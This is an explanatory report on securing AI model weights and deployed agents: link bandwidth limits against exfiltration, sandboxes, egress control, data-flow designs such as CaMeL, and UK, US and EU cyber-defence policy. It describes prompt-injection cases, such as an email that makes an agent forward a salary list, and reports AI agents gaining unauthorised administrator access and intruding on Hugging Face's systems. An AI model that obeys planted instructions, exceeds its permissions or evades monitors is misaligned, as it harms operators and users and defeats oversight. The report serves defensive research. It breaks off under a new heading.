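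Legitimate answers have to fit through the same link. One megabit per second carries roughly 20,000 English words per second, enough for 400 simultaneous replies at 50 words per second each. A popular service writing 100,000 replies at once would need about 240 megabits per second, and at that speed an attacker could send out a terabyte in nine hours. The limit therefore suits an internal research cluster better than a large public service. A public service would also have to look for unusual patterns in what it sends.

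Distribution also weakens the limit. An intruder inside fifty sites could take a different fiftieth of the weights from each and finish in under two days. A thief might also shrink the file by storing the weights less precisely, and a copy a quarter of the size would take only 23 days. The limit gives small secrets almost no protection, since an intruder could send out ten megabytes of passwords or research notes in 80 seconds.

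### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

The workloads behind the Hugging Face intrusion had no direct internet access, but this restriction did not stop the intrusion. OpenAI concluded that every security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls. Its plan for the research environment begins with two separate layers of network isolation around high-risk work, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster. Further controls should prevent a workload or a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

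High-risk code now has to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, which separate it more strongly from the host. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services these sandboxes can reach, because a single weak service could provide a way around both network layers.

OpenAI plans to have its own models test the defences regularly, and it is working towards continuous red-teaming, in which AI agents attack the system to find its faults. Frequent tests help because research systems change all the time. If changes open gaps at random moments, a test every 90 days leaves each gap open for 45 days on average, while a daily test leaves it open for half a day. But attackers with different models or methods may find gaps that OpenAI's models miss.

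OpenAI is also building tools to halt test runs across the company by type of work, agent or task. Its monitors now check models' written reasoning and actions, and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This last change requires no new barrier, but it may be the most important in the plan, because in June on-call staff could let a suspicious test continue.

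OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. This is encouraging, but the company applied the monitors to a case it already understood. A better test would be misbehaviour that their designers did not anticipate.

### Whether another layer is worth its cost

An operator can also use this arithmetic to decide where to spend money. Suppose a company faces one serious attack a year and losing its weights would cost $500 million. If three layers share a common cause of failure and fail together 2.05% of the time, a fourth layer with the same weakness reduces the expected loss by about $250,000 a year. Halving the probability of the common cause reduces it by about $5 million. Giving the backup system its own administrators and login may therefore be a better investment than another scanner.

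Added layers can also introduce flaws. Security tools often need broad access, and the attackers who reached LiteLLM in March got in through such a tool. Every layer adds settings that staff can get wrong and alarms that someone has to read.

Lost research time can be an even bigger drawback. The SL5 standard would require people to move large amounts of data on physical media unless developers can secure the network links. *Open Questions* acknowledges that this could severely restrict training across several sites, or rule it out. Sites that train a model together repeatedly exchange updates, which are often about as large as the model itself. Sending a one-terabyte update over a 1-megabit-per-second link would take 93 days.

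Companies will probably spend less on these measures than the public would want. Nevo argues that market forces alone won't solve the problem, even though AI companies have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property. A stolen model would also harm people outside the company, and a company that slows its research to protect them may fall behind a rival that doesn't.

The strictest measures make the most sense where a theft would be irreversible and the work can tolerate delay. RAND recommends its SL5 inference design for national security and emergency response, not for every service. A web shop that rents its computing power can't build such a facility and doesn't need one. It benefits more from short-lived tokens, a tested offline backup and a second administrator account that doesn't depend on the first.

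## Where should the boundary around a deployed agent be drawn?

Short-lived tokens and offline backups protect the web shop mainly against intruders. The shop's agent already has access to its systems, so it needs separate limits. A containment boundary is the enforced limit on what code a deployed agent can run, which outside services and people it can contact, which data it can read, and what it can change.

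Software outside the model has to enforce the boundary, because a model that has read a planted instruction may ignore a rule in its prompt. *Forget the sandbox* (Sabin, 2026) says that such boundaries have sometimes failed in 2026, and that Anthropic reported in October that its agents had acted outside their instructions during tests. It also points out that an agent with outside tools can do unintended things without leaving its sandbox.

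### Running code

A coding agent runs programs that nobody has reviewed. Like all programs, they use the kernel, the core of the operating system, to access files, memory and network connections. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host machine's kernel these programs can reach.

| Sandbox | What it shares with the host | Start-up | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The kernel | Fastest | One kernel flaw can be enough to let code out |
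| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | The kernel, but an extra program handles most requests first | A little slower | Slows programs that make many requests to the kernel |
| Lightweight virtual machine, such as Kata Containers | The hardware and the hypervisor | Slowest, because a second kernel has to start | Needs memory for the second kernel |

In the tests of Omega described earlier, a container started in 0.03 seconds and an ordinary virtual machine in 6.5 seconds. A lightweight virtual machine should fall in between, because it leaves out much of the simulated hardware. A platform can also shorten the wait by starting sandboxes before anyone needs them, though it then pays for the idle ones. According to *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Google's managed service does this with gVisor and supplies a sandbox in under a second. Microsoft offers managed Kata sandboxes for Kubernetes,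 while Amazon's Kubernetes customers have to install and patch gVisor or Kata themselves, which may cost a small company more than the computing.

Pirch and colleagues tested both OpenClaw and NemoClaw, the sandboxed version of OpenClaw, which also has a network filter. NemoClaw stopped five attacks that worked on OpenClaw alone. Four targeted the agent's program files, settings, environment and stored credentials, and the fifth fetched arbitrary web pages. NemoClaw didn't stop the attack that read other users' data, presumably because that data was inside the sandbox with the agent. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the two agents used different chat services.

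### Contacting outsiders and reading data

Egress control limits which outside addresses a workload may contact and how much data it may send. The safest starting point is to block everything and then list the exceptions. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* proposes a design in which the agent can reach only a DNS resolver, the model provider, and a gateway that handles all its tools. The list has to use domain names because the IP addresses behind them change.

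An agent can use a permitted service to send data to someone who isn't permitted to have it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that allows email, where an injected instruction can still make the agent send out private data in a plausible message. NemoClaw had a similar gap. Its filter blocked unapproved websites, but the agent could still message strangers through its approved chat service. The operator therefore needs a list of approved recipients as well as a list of approved servers. The model provider is also on the approved list, and it receives everything in the prompt.

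Limits on reading reduce what there is to leak. A tool that searches logs can remove passwords and personal details before it returns a result, and a proxy can hold the agent's credentials, as in Anthropic's later design. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends issuing these credentials for one task at a time:

1. When a user starts a task, the platform creates a token that records the user, the agent and the permitted purpose.
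2. When the agent needs a service, the harness exchanges this token for a short-lived one that works only for that service and action.
3. The service checks the new token itself and doesn't rely on the agent's account of what it may do.
4. The remaining permissions expire when the task ends.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* adds that the service should allow an action only if the user and the agent are both permitted to take it. This rule would have stopped the employee outside the IT department who got an agent to erase the firewall logs, because the employee had no permission to erase them.

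In an emergency, the operator needs one control to stop an agent's tasks and another to cancel its credentials. OpenAI notes that stopping a task may leave a token valid at another service, and that cancelling a credential doesn't stop work already under way.

### Changing things, with approval or a way back

An operator can undo a bad edit to a file with version history, but can't recall a private document once someone has read it. Approval is therefore most valuable for actions that nobody can reverse, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

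*Containing the Autonomous Operator* sorts an agent's tools by how much they can change. On live systems, the agent may read without approval and may also propose changes, since a person reviews each proposal before it takes effect. Direct changes need approval, and the system refuses deletions outright. Limits on the number of changes also stop an agent from repeatedly restarting a broken service, which can happen without an attacker.

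An approval has to apply to one exact action and expire soon. Otherwise, an agent could get approval for one payment and then make another. Spending limits don't replace approval. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a subscription is about to lapse and pays to renew it. The supplier and the amount may be within the rules, but the agent has committed the company to a contract that nobody asked for.

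If a company's agents perform 1,000 actions a day and a person spends 30 seconds approving each one, the approvals take more than eight hours. Sending only 3% of the actions to a person cuts this to 15 minutes, but something else then has to identify the actions that need review.

People may also stop reading the requests. Pirch and colleagues warn of approval fatigue and of users who grant too much access, both familiar from mobile phones. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* lists the same fatigue among its remaining risks, but neither paper measures it. The hospital phishing trial offers indirect evidence, since many of its lessons stayed open for only a few seconds, and an approval request that appears fifty times a day may get even less attention.

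### An email agent with three abilities

An agent that reads incoming email, holds private files and can send messages could leak those files to a stranger. For example, the stranger could email it an instruction to find the salary list and forward it. This attack works only if the agent can read the email, access the list and send it out, so removing any one of these abilities blocks it.

| Ability removed | How to remove it | What the agent can still do | Remaining danger |
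|---|---|---|---|
| Reading strangers' text | Accept email only from approved senders | Find files for colleagues and reply to them | Someone takes over a colleague's account |
| Access to private data | Give it a separate mailbox and no private files | Answer public enquiries | It sends spam or false promises in the company's name |
| Sending freely | Allow only fixed recipients, or have a person check each draft | Summarise email and write drafts | The summary is false, or the person approves without reading |

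Taking away the private files isn't enough if the agent can still search the owner's whole inbox, because an inbox is private data too.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

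An agent can sometimes change its pair of abilities partway through a session. It might search the web without access to private data, then lose its outside connection and open the company's files. It can't safely regain that connection, because its prompt now contains both text from the web and private data.

The rule is easy to check and doesn't depend on how good the model is, but it leaves several problems open, some of which Meta acknowledges. An agent with only two of the properties can still make mistakes. For example, one that reads only trusted text could accidentally delete a database. Some useful agents run in the background, where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective. The rule also counts abilities within one session, but a note planted in an agent's memory can take effect in a later session, as in the help-desk example. An operator who relies on the rule therefore has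 to treat saved notes as untrustworthy input unless they come from a trusted source.

### Tracking where data came from

The email agent is most useful with all three abilities, and data-flow designs are meant to let it keep them. These designs record where each piece of data came from and limit what that data may influence. Google DeepMind published the first full design of this kind for agents, CaMeL, in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains CaMeL's two language models and the interpreter that runs between them.

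Suppose the owner asks the agent to send Monday's meeting notes to Bob, whose address is somewhere in the inbox. The task then runs as follows:

1. The privileged model sees the owner's request and the list of tools, but none of the emails. It writes a short program that searches the inbox, extracts Bob's address, fetches the notes and sends them.
2. The interpreter runs the program. When it reaches the emails, it passes them to the quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return an answer in a fixed form, in this case an email address.
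3. The interpreter stores the address with a tag that records its source and who may read it. Anything the program computes from the address inherits the tag.
4. Before sending the notes, the interpreter checks the tags against the operator's policy. It might refuse to send private notes to an address that came from a stranger's email.

A planted instruction can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model wrote the program without access to that instruction. It could still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The tags are meant to catch this, but they only help if the operator has written a suitable policy.

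Later systems extend the idea in different directions. CaMeL checks each tool call just before it happens, so a forbidden step near the end of a long task wastes all the work before it. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole program before it starts. They turn it into a diagram of every path it could take, then test the paths against rules such as

**AG**(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

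Under this rule, whenever the agent sends money on any path through its plan, neither the recipient nor the amount may come from untrusted data. If a path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path so that the model can repair its plan. The checker assumes that a loop may run any number of times, so it rejects some safe plans.

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) hides the private data itself from the agent. When the agent opens an invoice, a gateway keeps the original and gives the agent a reference number and a short summary. The agent can then propose sending the numbered invoice to someone. If a policy service approves that exact request, a separate program checks the approval, fetches the invoice and sends it. If the agent changes the recipient after approval, the program won't send the invoice. The summaries deliberately reveal some of the data, but the gateway limits them to eight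 items per group and cuts text fields at 512 characters.

Fides, described in *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness and enforces those labels as the agent runs. A common difficulty with such systems is that labels spread. A report based on one untrusted email becomes untrusted, and so does any decision based on the report. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists safe rules for relaxing labels as an unsolved problem.

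### Protection that stops at the edge of one agent

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested three cooperating agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read job applicants' records from a database, one coordinated the work and one sent messages. An instruction planted in the database reached the messaging agent in the coordinator's orders, and the messaging agent sent the applicants' data to an outsider, even though each agent had kept to its own plan.

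Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that this weakness is general. If one agent can instruct another based on what a tool returned, and some tool returns untrusted data, protecting each agent separately can't guarantee how the group behaves.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, resembles the one for SQL injection. Agents pass instructions and data to each other in separate channels, and the interpreter keeps tool output out of the instructions. Untrusted data can still determine which of the planned steps an agent takes, but it can't add new ones. The current program inherits a flaw from CaMeL's interpreter, which sometimes fails to detect that a value depends on untrusted data.

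### Attacks stopped, tasks lost and time added

Much of the evidence on these designs comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in office work, chat, banking and travel. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the benchmark's attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks. Later tests confirm the security result, but their task completion rates vary widely.

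Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo to groups of agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. CaMeL cut the success rate from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1, but no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without it.

In the same team's tests on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for those two models. Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to its plan before seeing any data, so it could not add an unplanned step after an unexpected reply, as an ordinary agent can.

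With GPT-5.5, CaMeL reduced the number of finished tasks and didn't measurably improve security. But the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large competition in which people who adapted their attacks had some success against every leading model tested. CaMeL's main advantage is that its protection against added steps doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. An operator has to decide whether that assurance is worth losing about one task in eight.

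*Agent-Sentry* (2026) found a much larger loss. It compares CaMeL with Progent, which enforces detailed rules on tool calls, and with its own system, which checks whether untrusted sources influenced sensitive parts of a tool call.

| Design | Attacks blocked | Usefulness score | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 99.3% | 31.0% | 26.6 |
| Progent | 88.4% | 93.7% | 4.3 |
| Agent-Sentry | 94.3% | 95.1% | 4.3 |

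Differences in set-up probably explain part of the gap between 31% and the better results elsewhere. CaMeL's privileged model has to write a program that handles a tool's output before it sees that output, so it needs a description of the format. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to get reasonable results. *MetaPermit* (2026) found that CaMeL's performance also depends on whether the model reliably writes programs the interpreter can read. In its tests, much of CaMeL's low attack success rate came from runs in which the agent failed at both the attacker's task and the owner's, so the rate is of little use without the share of tasks completed.

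The alternatives have weaknesses too. In *Agent-Sentry*'s second set of tests, Progent's usefulness score fell to 69.2%. Agent-Sentry let through 5.7% of attacks, so an attacker who can keep trying would soon succeed.

Ma and Schmid tested SecureClaw with GPT-4o mini, an old and weak model. The share of AgentDojo attacks that succeeded fell from 31.5% to 0.6%, but the agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks (61%, down from 70%). When the tasks included attacks, it completed 57% of them, up from 47%, perhaps because the attacks no longer diverted it. In a separate test of final answers and internal messages, the share of cases with a leak fell from 94% to 3%.

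CaMeL is also slow. In *ToolFence* (2026), it took 81.7 seconds per task, about 13 times as long as an unprotected agent. ToolFence's own method took 10.3 seconds, because it compares most actions with an approved plan and calls a model only when they don't match. *AttriGuard* (2026) found that CaMeL multiplied the delay by a factor of ten to a hundred or more. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) measured smaller slowdowns for other designs: 1.2 times the normal running time for Progent, 3.7 times for its own method and 7.3 times for DRIFT. A delay of more than a minute would hardly matter for an agent that sorts invoices overnight, but it would for one that answers customers in a chat.

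### Inside the agent's program, or outside it?

Two proposed architectures differ in how much of the agent they trust. Pirch and colleagues compare an agent to an operating system. The model is like a user who may be deceived, tools are like requests to the kernel, and the prompt is like working memory. The program that runs the agent is like the kernel and has to enforce the rules whatever the model outputs. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* draws the boundary further out. It treats both the model and the agent's program as untrusted, so the surrounding Kubernetes cluster enforces the rules.

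A boundary inside the program can use more information, such as who made a request and which email an address came from. CaMeL has to work inside the program because only the interpreter can follow each value through the task. But an inner boundary depends on the program being secure, and Pirch and colleagues found that many current agents run the model's loop, the tools and file access with the same privileges. A boundary outside the program is harder for the agent to tamper with, but the only information available there may be that a valid account is requesting a change.

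The Kubernetes design therefore checks important actions twice. If a line planted in a log leads the agent to try to shut down the checkout service, the gateway should refuse because it has access to both the task and the exact request. If a misconfigured gateway allows the request, the cluster's own control software still applies a simpler rule that no agent may reduce a live service to zero copies. This second check also works if someone steals the agent's token and bypasses the gateway.

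Neither architecture has been fully tested. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* reports no measurements of attacks, delays or costs. Its evidence is four imagined attacks and a table matching threats to controls, and it leaves the experiments to future work. Pirch and colleagues measured how existing agents fail, but they didn't build an agent on their own principles and repeat the attacks on it. The comparison of OpenClaw with NemoClaw supports one part of both proposals by showing that an outer sandbox stopped real attacks, but the sandbox didn't separate one user's data from another's inside the agent.

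### The five governments' advice and how people use agents

In May 2026 guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies in the rest of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance made recommendations for each part of this boundary. Every agent should have its own cryptographic identity, the minimum access for its task, and credentials issued only when it needs them for a privileged action. Operators should keep a list of approved tools, isolate risky agents from one another, and prevent agents from altering their own logs or permissions.

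The system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. For high-stakes actions, the agencies want several agents to agree before a person approves. They recommend starting with little autonomy, expanding it gradually and keeping the ability to return to an earlier version. Organisations should first ask whether a simpler form of automation would be enough, or whether the task is worth doing.

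The strictest recommendation, from the agencies, is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. This would keep private files away from an agent altogether, whereas Meta's rule would let it read both private files and strangers' email, provided it couldn't send anything out freely. The agencies' guidance isn't consistent about this limit, though, because it also includes rules for privileged credentials and high-stakes approvals, which would be largely unnecessary if every organisation kept to low-risk work.

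Many people already use agents for riskier work. The agencies themselves observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. Pirch and colleagues report that owners let agents like OpenClaw configure services and trade shares. Sabin reports that Censys found more than 54,000 OpenClaw control panels reachable from the internet. OpenClaw is designed to use its owner's accounts, though an exposed panel isn't necessarily vulnerable. These reports don't show what share of all agent use is sensitive, but they suggest that many users aren't following the advice.

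Following it can also delay urgent work. Hugging Face used agents to analyse its attack logs, a sensitive, high-stakes task, and doing it by hand would have delayed the response by weeks. OpenAI, which sells agents and so has an interest in their wider use, warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work may push employees towards tools with less oversight.

The agencies' limit is a sensible starting point for an organisation that doesn't yet know what its agents can reach. Other organisations can use a more precise measure that OpenAI suggests, which is the most serious outcome an agent can cause before an independent person or system has to make a new decision. By that measure, the web shop could let its agent repair the login code if the agent can only propose the change, has a token for only that repository and can't send the code anywhere else. An agent that pays suppliers would need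 approval for each new supplier or contract, even if every payment is small.

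## What can a national cyber capability do that operators cannot?

The web shop can limit what its own agent does, but it can't find out whether a foreign spy agency is preparing to attack its hosting company, and the law doesn't let it break into the attackers' computers. A state may be able to do both. Its national cyber capability is the people, powers, intelligence and tools it uses to defend networks in its territory.

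Operators can buy much of what a state might offer, such as scanners and security advice. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says in *Introducing Active Cyber Defence 2.0* that it should take on work where the market leaves a gap, or where being part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ gives it a particular advantage.

### What operators lack

Intelligence agencies can learn of an attack from the attackers' communications, before any trace appears in the victim's logs. Companies can't lawfully collect such information, so they depend on the state to warn them. A detailed warning is more useful but may reveal how the agency got the information.

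Companies have few legal powers against attackers. GitHub could block the people behind ShadowRay 2.0 from its service, but they opened another account within two hours. Police can seize servers and arrest the suspects they can reach. Britain's National Cyber Force, which carries out offensive cyber operations, works with the National Crime Agency to disrupt online criminals. Attackers can still rebuild if they are in a country that refuses to cooperate.

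A state agency can also compare incidents across companies. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed that about three quarters involved states, a proportion no single victim could have worked out. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) point out that attackers already split their work among several AI models and platforms, so each provider may hold too little evidence to recognise the attack.

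Suppose attackers target 30 organisations, as in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed, and each organisation has an independent 10% chance of noticing in time. On average, only three would notice. But the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, so a fast shared warning could help most of the others. It would help less if the attackers' agents changed their methods from one target to the next.

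Finally, companies are likely to spend too little on security because, as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) points out, they don't bear the full cost of a breach. Suppose a safeguard costs £2 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a shutdown by 10 percentage points. If a shutdown would cost the company £10 million and its customers and suppliers another £40 million, the safeguard saves the company an average of £1 million a year, so the company won't buy it. But it saves the company, customers and suppliers together an average of £5 million a year, which is more than it costs.

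Closing each of these gaps requires different state functions. The Cabinet Office's *Security Minister issues Call to Action at a moment of “national reckoning”* (2026) describes the National Cyber Action Plan of 9 December 2026, the source of several of the British examples below.

| State function | Gap it fills | British example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Secret intelligence | Free alerts about vulnerabilities | Someone has to act on them |
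| Standards | Harm to others | Security certificates for government suppliers | A company can pass the check and still be insecure |
| Mandatory reporting | View across companies | Planned reports of ransomware attacks | Victims may not know what happened |
| Shared testing | View across companies | Government tests of advanced AI models | Test networks are simpler than real ones |
| Disruption | Legal powers | National Cyber Force operations | Attackers can rebuild |
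| Emergency help | Harm to others | Planned support for businesses in major incidents | Too few responders if many companies need help at once |

### The UK's Cyber Shield

Britain has the most ambitious plan to automate these functions. Its security minister, Dan Jarvis, announced a "national cyber shield" in April 2026 and asked leading AI companies to help build it. In May, GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, said the agency had drawn up a blueprint. Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years* reports that the shield's agents would identify threats to energy, water, healthcare, transport and financial services.

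The NCSC published its design on 7 July. "Red" agents would probe systems for weaknesses, while "blue" agents would defend them in real time. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* lists six requirements:

1. AI that is reliable and explainable enough to use on live systems.
2. Agents that communicate securely and can work for one organisation or take part in a national operation.
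3. Automatic discovery and mitigation of flaws on a scale that people couldn't manage.
4. Rapid sharing between organisations, so that each can detect and contain intruders that another has seen.
5. Automated scanning of important British internet addresses for exposed flaws.
6. Automated countermeasures across the country, such as blocking a malicious domain.

Suppose a hospital's red agent finds an old booking server with a known flaw. The blue agent finds in the logs that an intruder has already used the flaw, and isolates the server from the network. It then sends a description of the intrusion to other hospitals, whose agents search their own logs. Meanwhile, the national scan looks for similar servers elsewhere, and a central service blocks the domain that the intruder used.

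The hardest question in this example is who may disconnect the server. According to Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*, the agents would work within limits set by their owners, government bodies or regulators. The Stack's *The UK wants AI agents running “national-level” cyber ops* quotes the NCSC's plan for agents that "run national-level operations on behalf of the country". The design allows both local and national control, but the published accounts don't specify who prevails in a dispute. The hospital and the NCSC need to agree beforehand who can overrule whom, because the hospital knows which patients need the server tonight, while the NCSC may know what the intruder plans to do next.

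The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not. The NCSC acknowledges that some functions need significant research progress. Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input* describes agents that would first identify flaws and threats, then gradually move towards automated repair.

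Repair is difficult partly because defenders have to keep the service running. An attacker who crashes one machine can try another, but a defensive agent that crashes a hospital's booking server harms the hospital it is supposed to protect. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake as saying that "all defensive problems are political problems". Defenders often need permission from people with other priorities, and faster agents don't necessarily make those people decide faster.

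### Money and progress since July

The government has funded the first phase. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) reports that the October Budget package gave Cyber Shield £60 million, including a £25 million challenge fund for British AI and security companies. Another £70 million will set up a centre that uses AI to find vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. The government will also plan a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which companies can test defensive agents under adapted rules.

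In its announcement, the Treasury gave no deployment date and didn't say how far the tools may act without human oversight. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AI tools had already found 500 previously unknown flaws in parts of the public sector. That is evidence that AI can find flaws, but not that Cyber Shield can repair them.

In November, the NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) still described a programme "to build" agentic detection, analysis and response. The same month, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned that Britain faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. If Cyber Shield takes the full five years from May 2026, it could arrive about two and a half years after that two-year period ends.

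Even the two-year warning may overestimate the time available. *UK Announces AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” As Frontier Model Fears Escalate* (Asokan, 2026) notes that the NCSC had not yet detected an attack by a fully autonomous AI system when it announced its design in July. The intrusion at Hugging Face began the same week as the announcement.

### What the law requires of data centres

Britain has classed data centres as critical national infrastructure since September 2024. This status brings government support during emergencies but doesn't by itself impose security duties, which the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add. Martin reports in *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan* that the bill will bring data centres and some companies that manage other firms' computers under regulation for the first time. As introduced, the bill would require an initial report of a serious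 incident within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72.

The National Cyber Action Plan adds fewer binding rules than its announcement suggests. The Cabinet Office says the government will ban ransomware payments by public bodies and critical infrastructure providers and make medium-sized and large businesses report attacks. Martin finds that the ban covers only "select" infrastructure organisations and that the government has scaled back its original reporting proposals. Most of the other measures for businesses are voluntary. The Cabinet Office also highlights £2.5 billion for military cyber forces, but the government had already committed that money in June, so it isn't new spending on protecting data centres.

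None of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors in the United States is specifically for data centres, although many data centres fall under information technology or communications. A 2022 law, CIRCIA, sets deadlines for covered operators to report major incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but leaves much of the detail to a rule from CISA. Before that rule was final, IAPS asked the government to make sure the rule covered the relevant AI data centres.

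Much recent American policy is less binding on companies. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* reports that the March 2026 cyber strategy promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for defence and disruption. An executive order of 2 June gave the Treasury the lead on a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can voluntarily coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. It also told the NSA, NIST, CISA and other officials to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. NIST is adapting its security controls for AI systems and has a voluntary draft for AI data centres, and the US took part in the Five Eyes advice on agents.

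The European Union has gone further in law. Its NIS2 directive classes data-centre providers as digital infrastructure, requires them to manage cyber risks and holds their senior managers accountable for doing so. Providers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month. Member states had to write these rules into national law by October 2024, but many were late. The EU also funds a reserve of private security companies that can assist in major incidents, which is closer to emergency help than to Cyber Shield's automatic repair.

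A 2024 amendment to Singapore's Cybersecurity Act lets the regulator designate large cloud and data-centre companies as providers of "foundational digital infrastructure", which must follow security codes and report certain incidents. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency also published non-binding draft guidance on securing AI agents in October 2025. A small state can write such rules quickly, but it has less leverage over foreign companies that build the models.

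### Proposals for standards and shared evidence

IAPS recommends that governments develop a security standard for AI data centres in phases, starting with current good practice and moving up to protection against capable states. Governments could require the standard when they buy computing or approve chip exports, and companies could use it to prove their security to insurers and customers. Secure data centres could then win business over insecure ones, which would partly correct the incentive problem.

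Some of the necessary protections still need research. IAPS wants public money for hardening chips against side-channel attacks, securing hardware supply chains and stopping the theft of model weights. It proposes that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, add two programme managers. It also wants governments to identify data-centre components made in China and shift their production to more trusted places, since a supplier could tamper with parts or cut off deliveries.

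IAPS also proposes that companies report incidents and near misses to governments, which could send back declassified intelligence. In 2023, OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach because it judged that the attacker was acting alone. A government with reports from several companies might have been able to check that judgement. Near misses matter because they give earlier warning. OpenAI, for example, found its agents with unauthorised administrator access six days before they entered Hugging Face's servers.

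In a later study led from IAPS, Mittelsteadt and colleagues arrange defences into four layers. These aim to *delay* the spread of dangerous cyber abilities, *defend* targets by making them harder to attack, *detect* hostile agents at work, and *disrupt* those agents by stopping them and imposing costs on whoever sent them. The team prioritises detection because the authorities can't disrupt an attack they haven't noticed, and because policymakers have little data on how common such attacks are.

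One of its proposals is an identifier for agents that interact with critical infrastructure. Each agent would carry a cryptographic credential, and operators would log its activity. An attacker wouldn't register honestly, but once legitimate agents carried identifiers, an agent without one would stand out. Attackers could still use stolen identifiers. Another proposal is an international exchange where AI companies and cloud providers would pool signs of hostile agents and coordinate their response. That would put the evidence from the 30-target example in one place.

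*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the American think tank CSIS, focuses on what the US government could do with its money and existing powers. It recommends a security baseline for the software that federal agencies buy, which suppliers would have a commercial reason to meet. The baseline would apply to agencies and contractors six months after the government sets the criteria. CSIS also wants Congress to fund repairs at small businesses, local utilities and open-source projects, which often lack money and technical staff.

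CSIS proposes that CISA design a system for tracking breaches and that a new federally funded research centre run much of it. The centre would anonymise reports, use consistent definitions and publish trends every quarter. CSIS also supports the executive order's 30-day government review of new frontier models before release. The review would look for sharp increases in 10 to 15 dangerous abilities, including cyberattacks, and 10 to 15 kinds of misbehaviour, such as evading oversight. A short review would limit the burden on developers but would miss problems that appear only after long use.

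### Central control and automatic mistakes

A system that can change computers in every hospital and power company would be a valuable target, and a government would not necessarily be better at protecting it. IAPS notes that attackers often breach even high-security government systems. Martin reports that the British government admitted in January 2026 that its long-standing approach to securing its own systems had failed.

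The federated design could limit this danger. If the NCSC sends warnings and proposed repairs, and each operator's software decides whether to apply them, a thief who breaks into the central system gets no administrator rights at a hospital. But local approval also slows the response, and a hospital that approves everything automatically gives most of the control back to the centre.

Defensive agents could do damage without any attacker. Suppose a national service checks a million domains a day, of which 100 are malicious. If it catches all 100 but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, it blocks about 1,000 legitimate domains, ten for every malicious one. Trying each block on a few networks first would expose some mistakes, and blocks that expire automatically would limit the harm from the rest.

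A UK government policy paper on the cyber industry lists accountability for autonomous defence and its possible collateral damage among the open questions. Offensive agents carry a greater risk because the people who deploy them might lose control of them. Just Security recommends that high-risk operations require a written risk assessment and then approval from senior officials, and that states promise not to use such agents against nuclear command systems. A careful government would follow these rules, but its rivals might not.

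### Delay, secrecy and foreign technology

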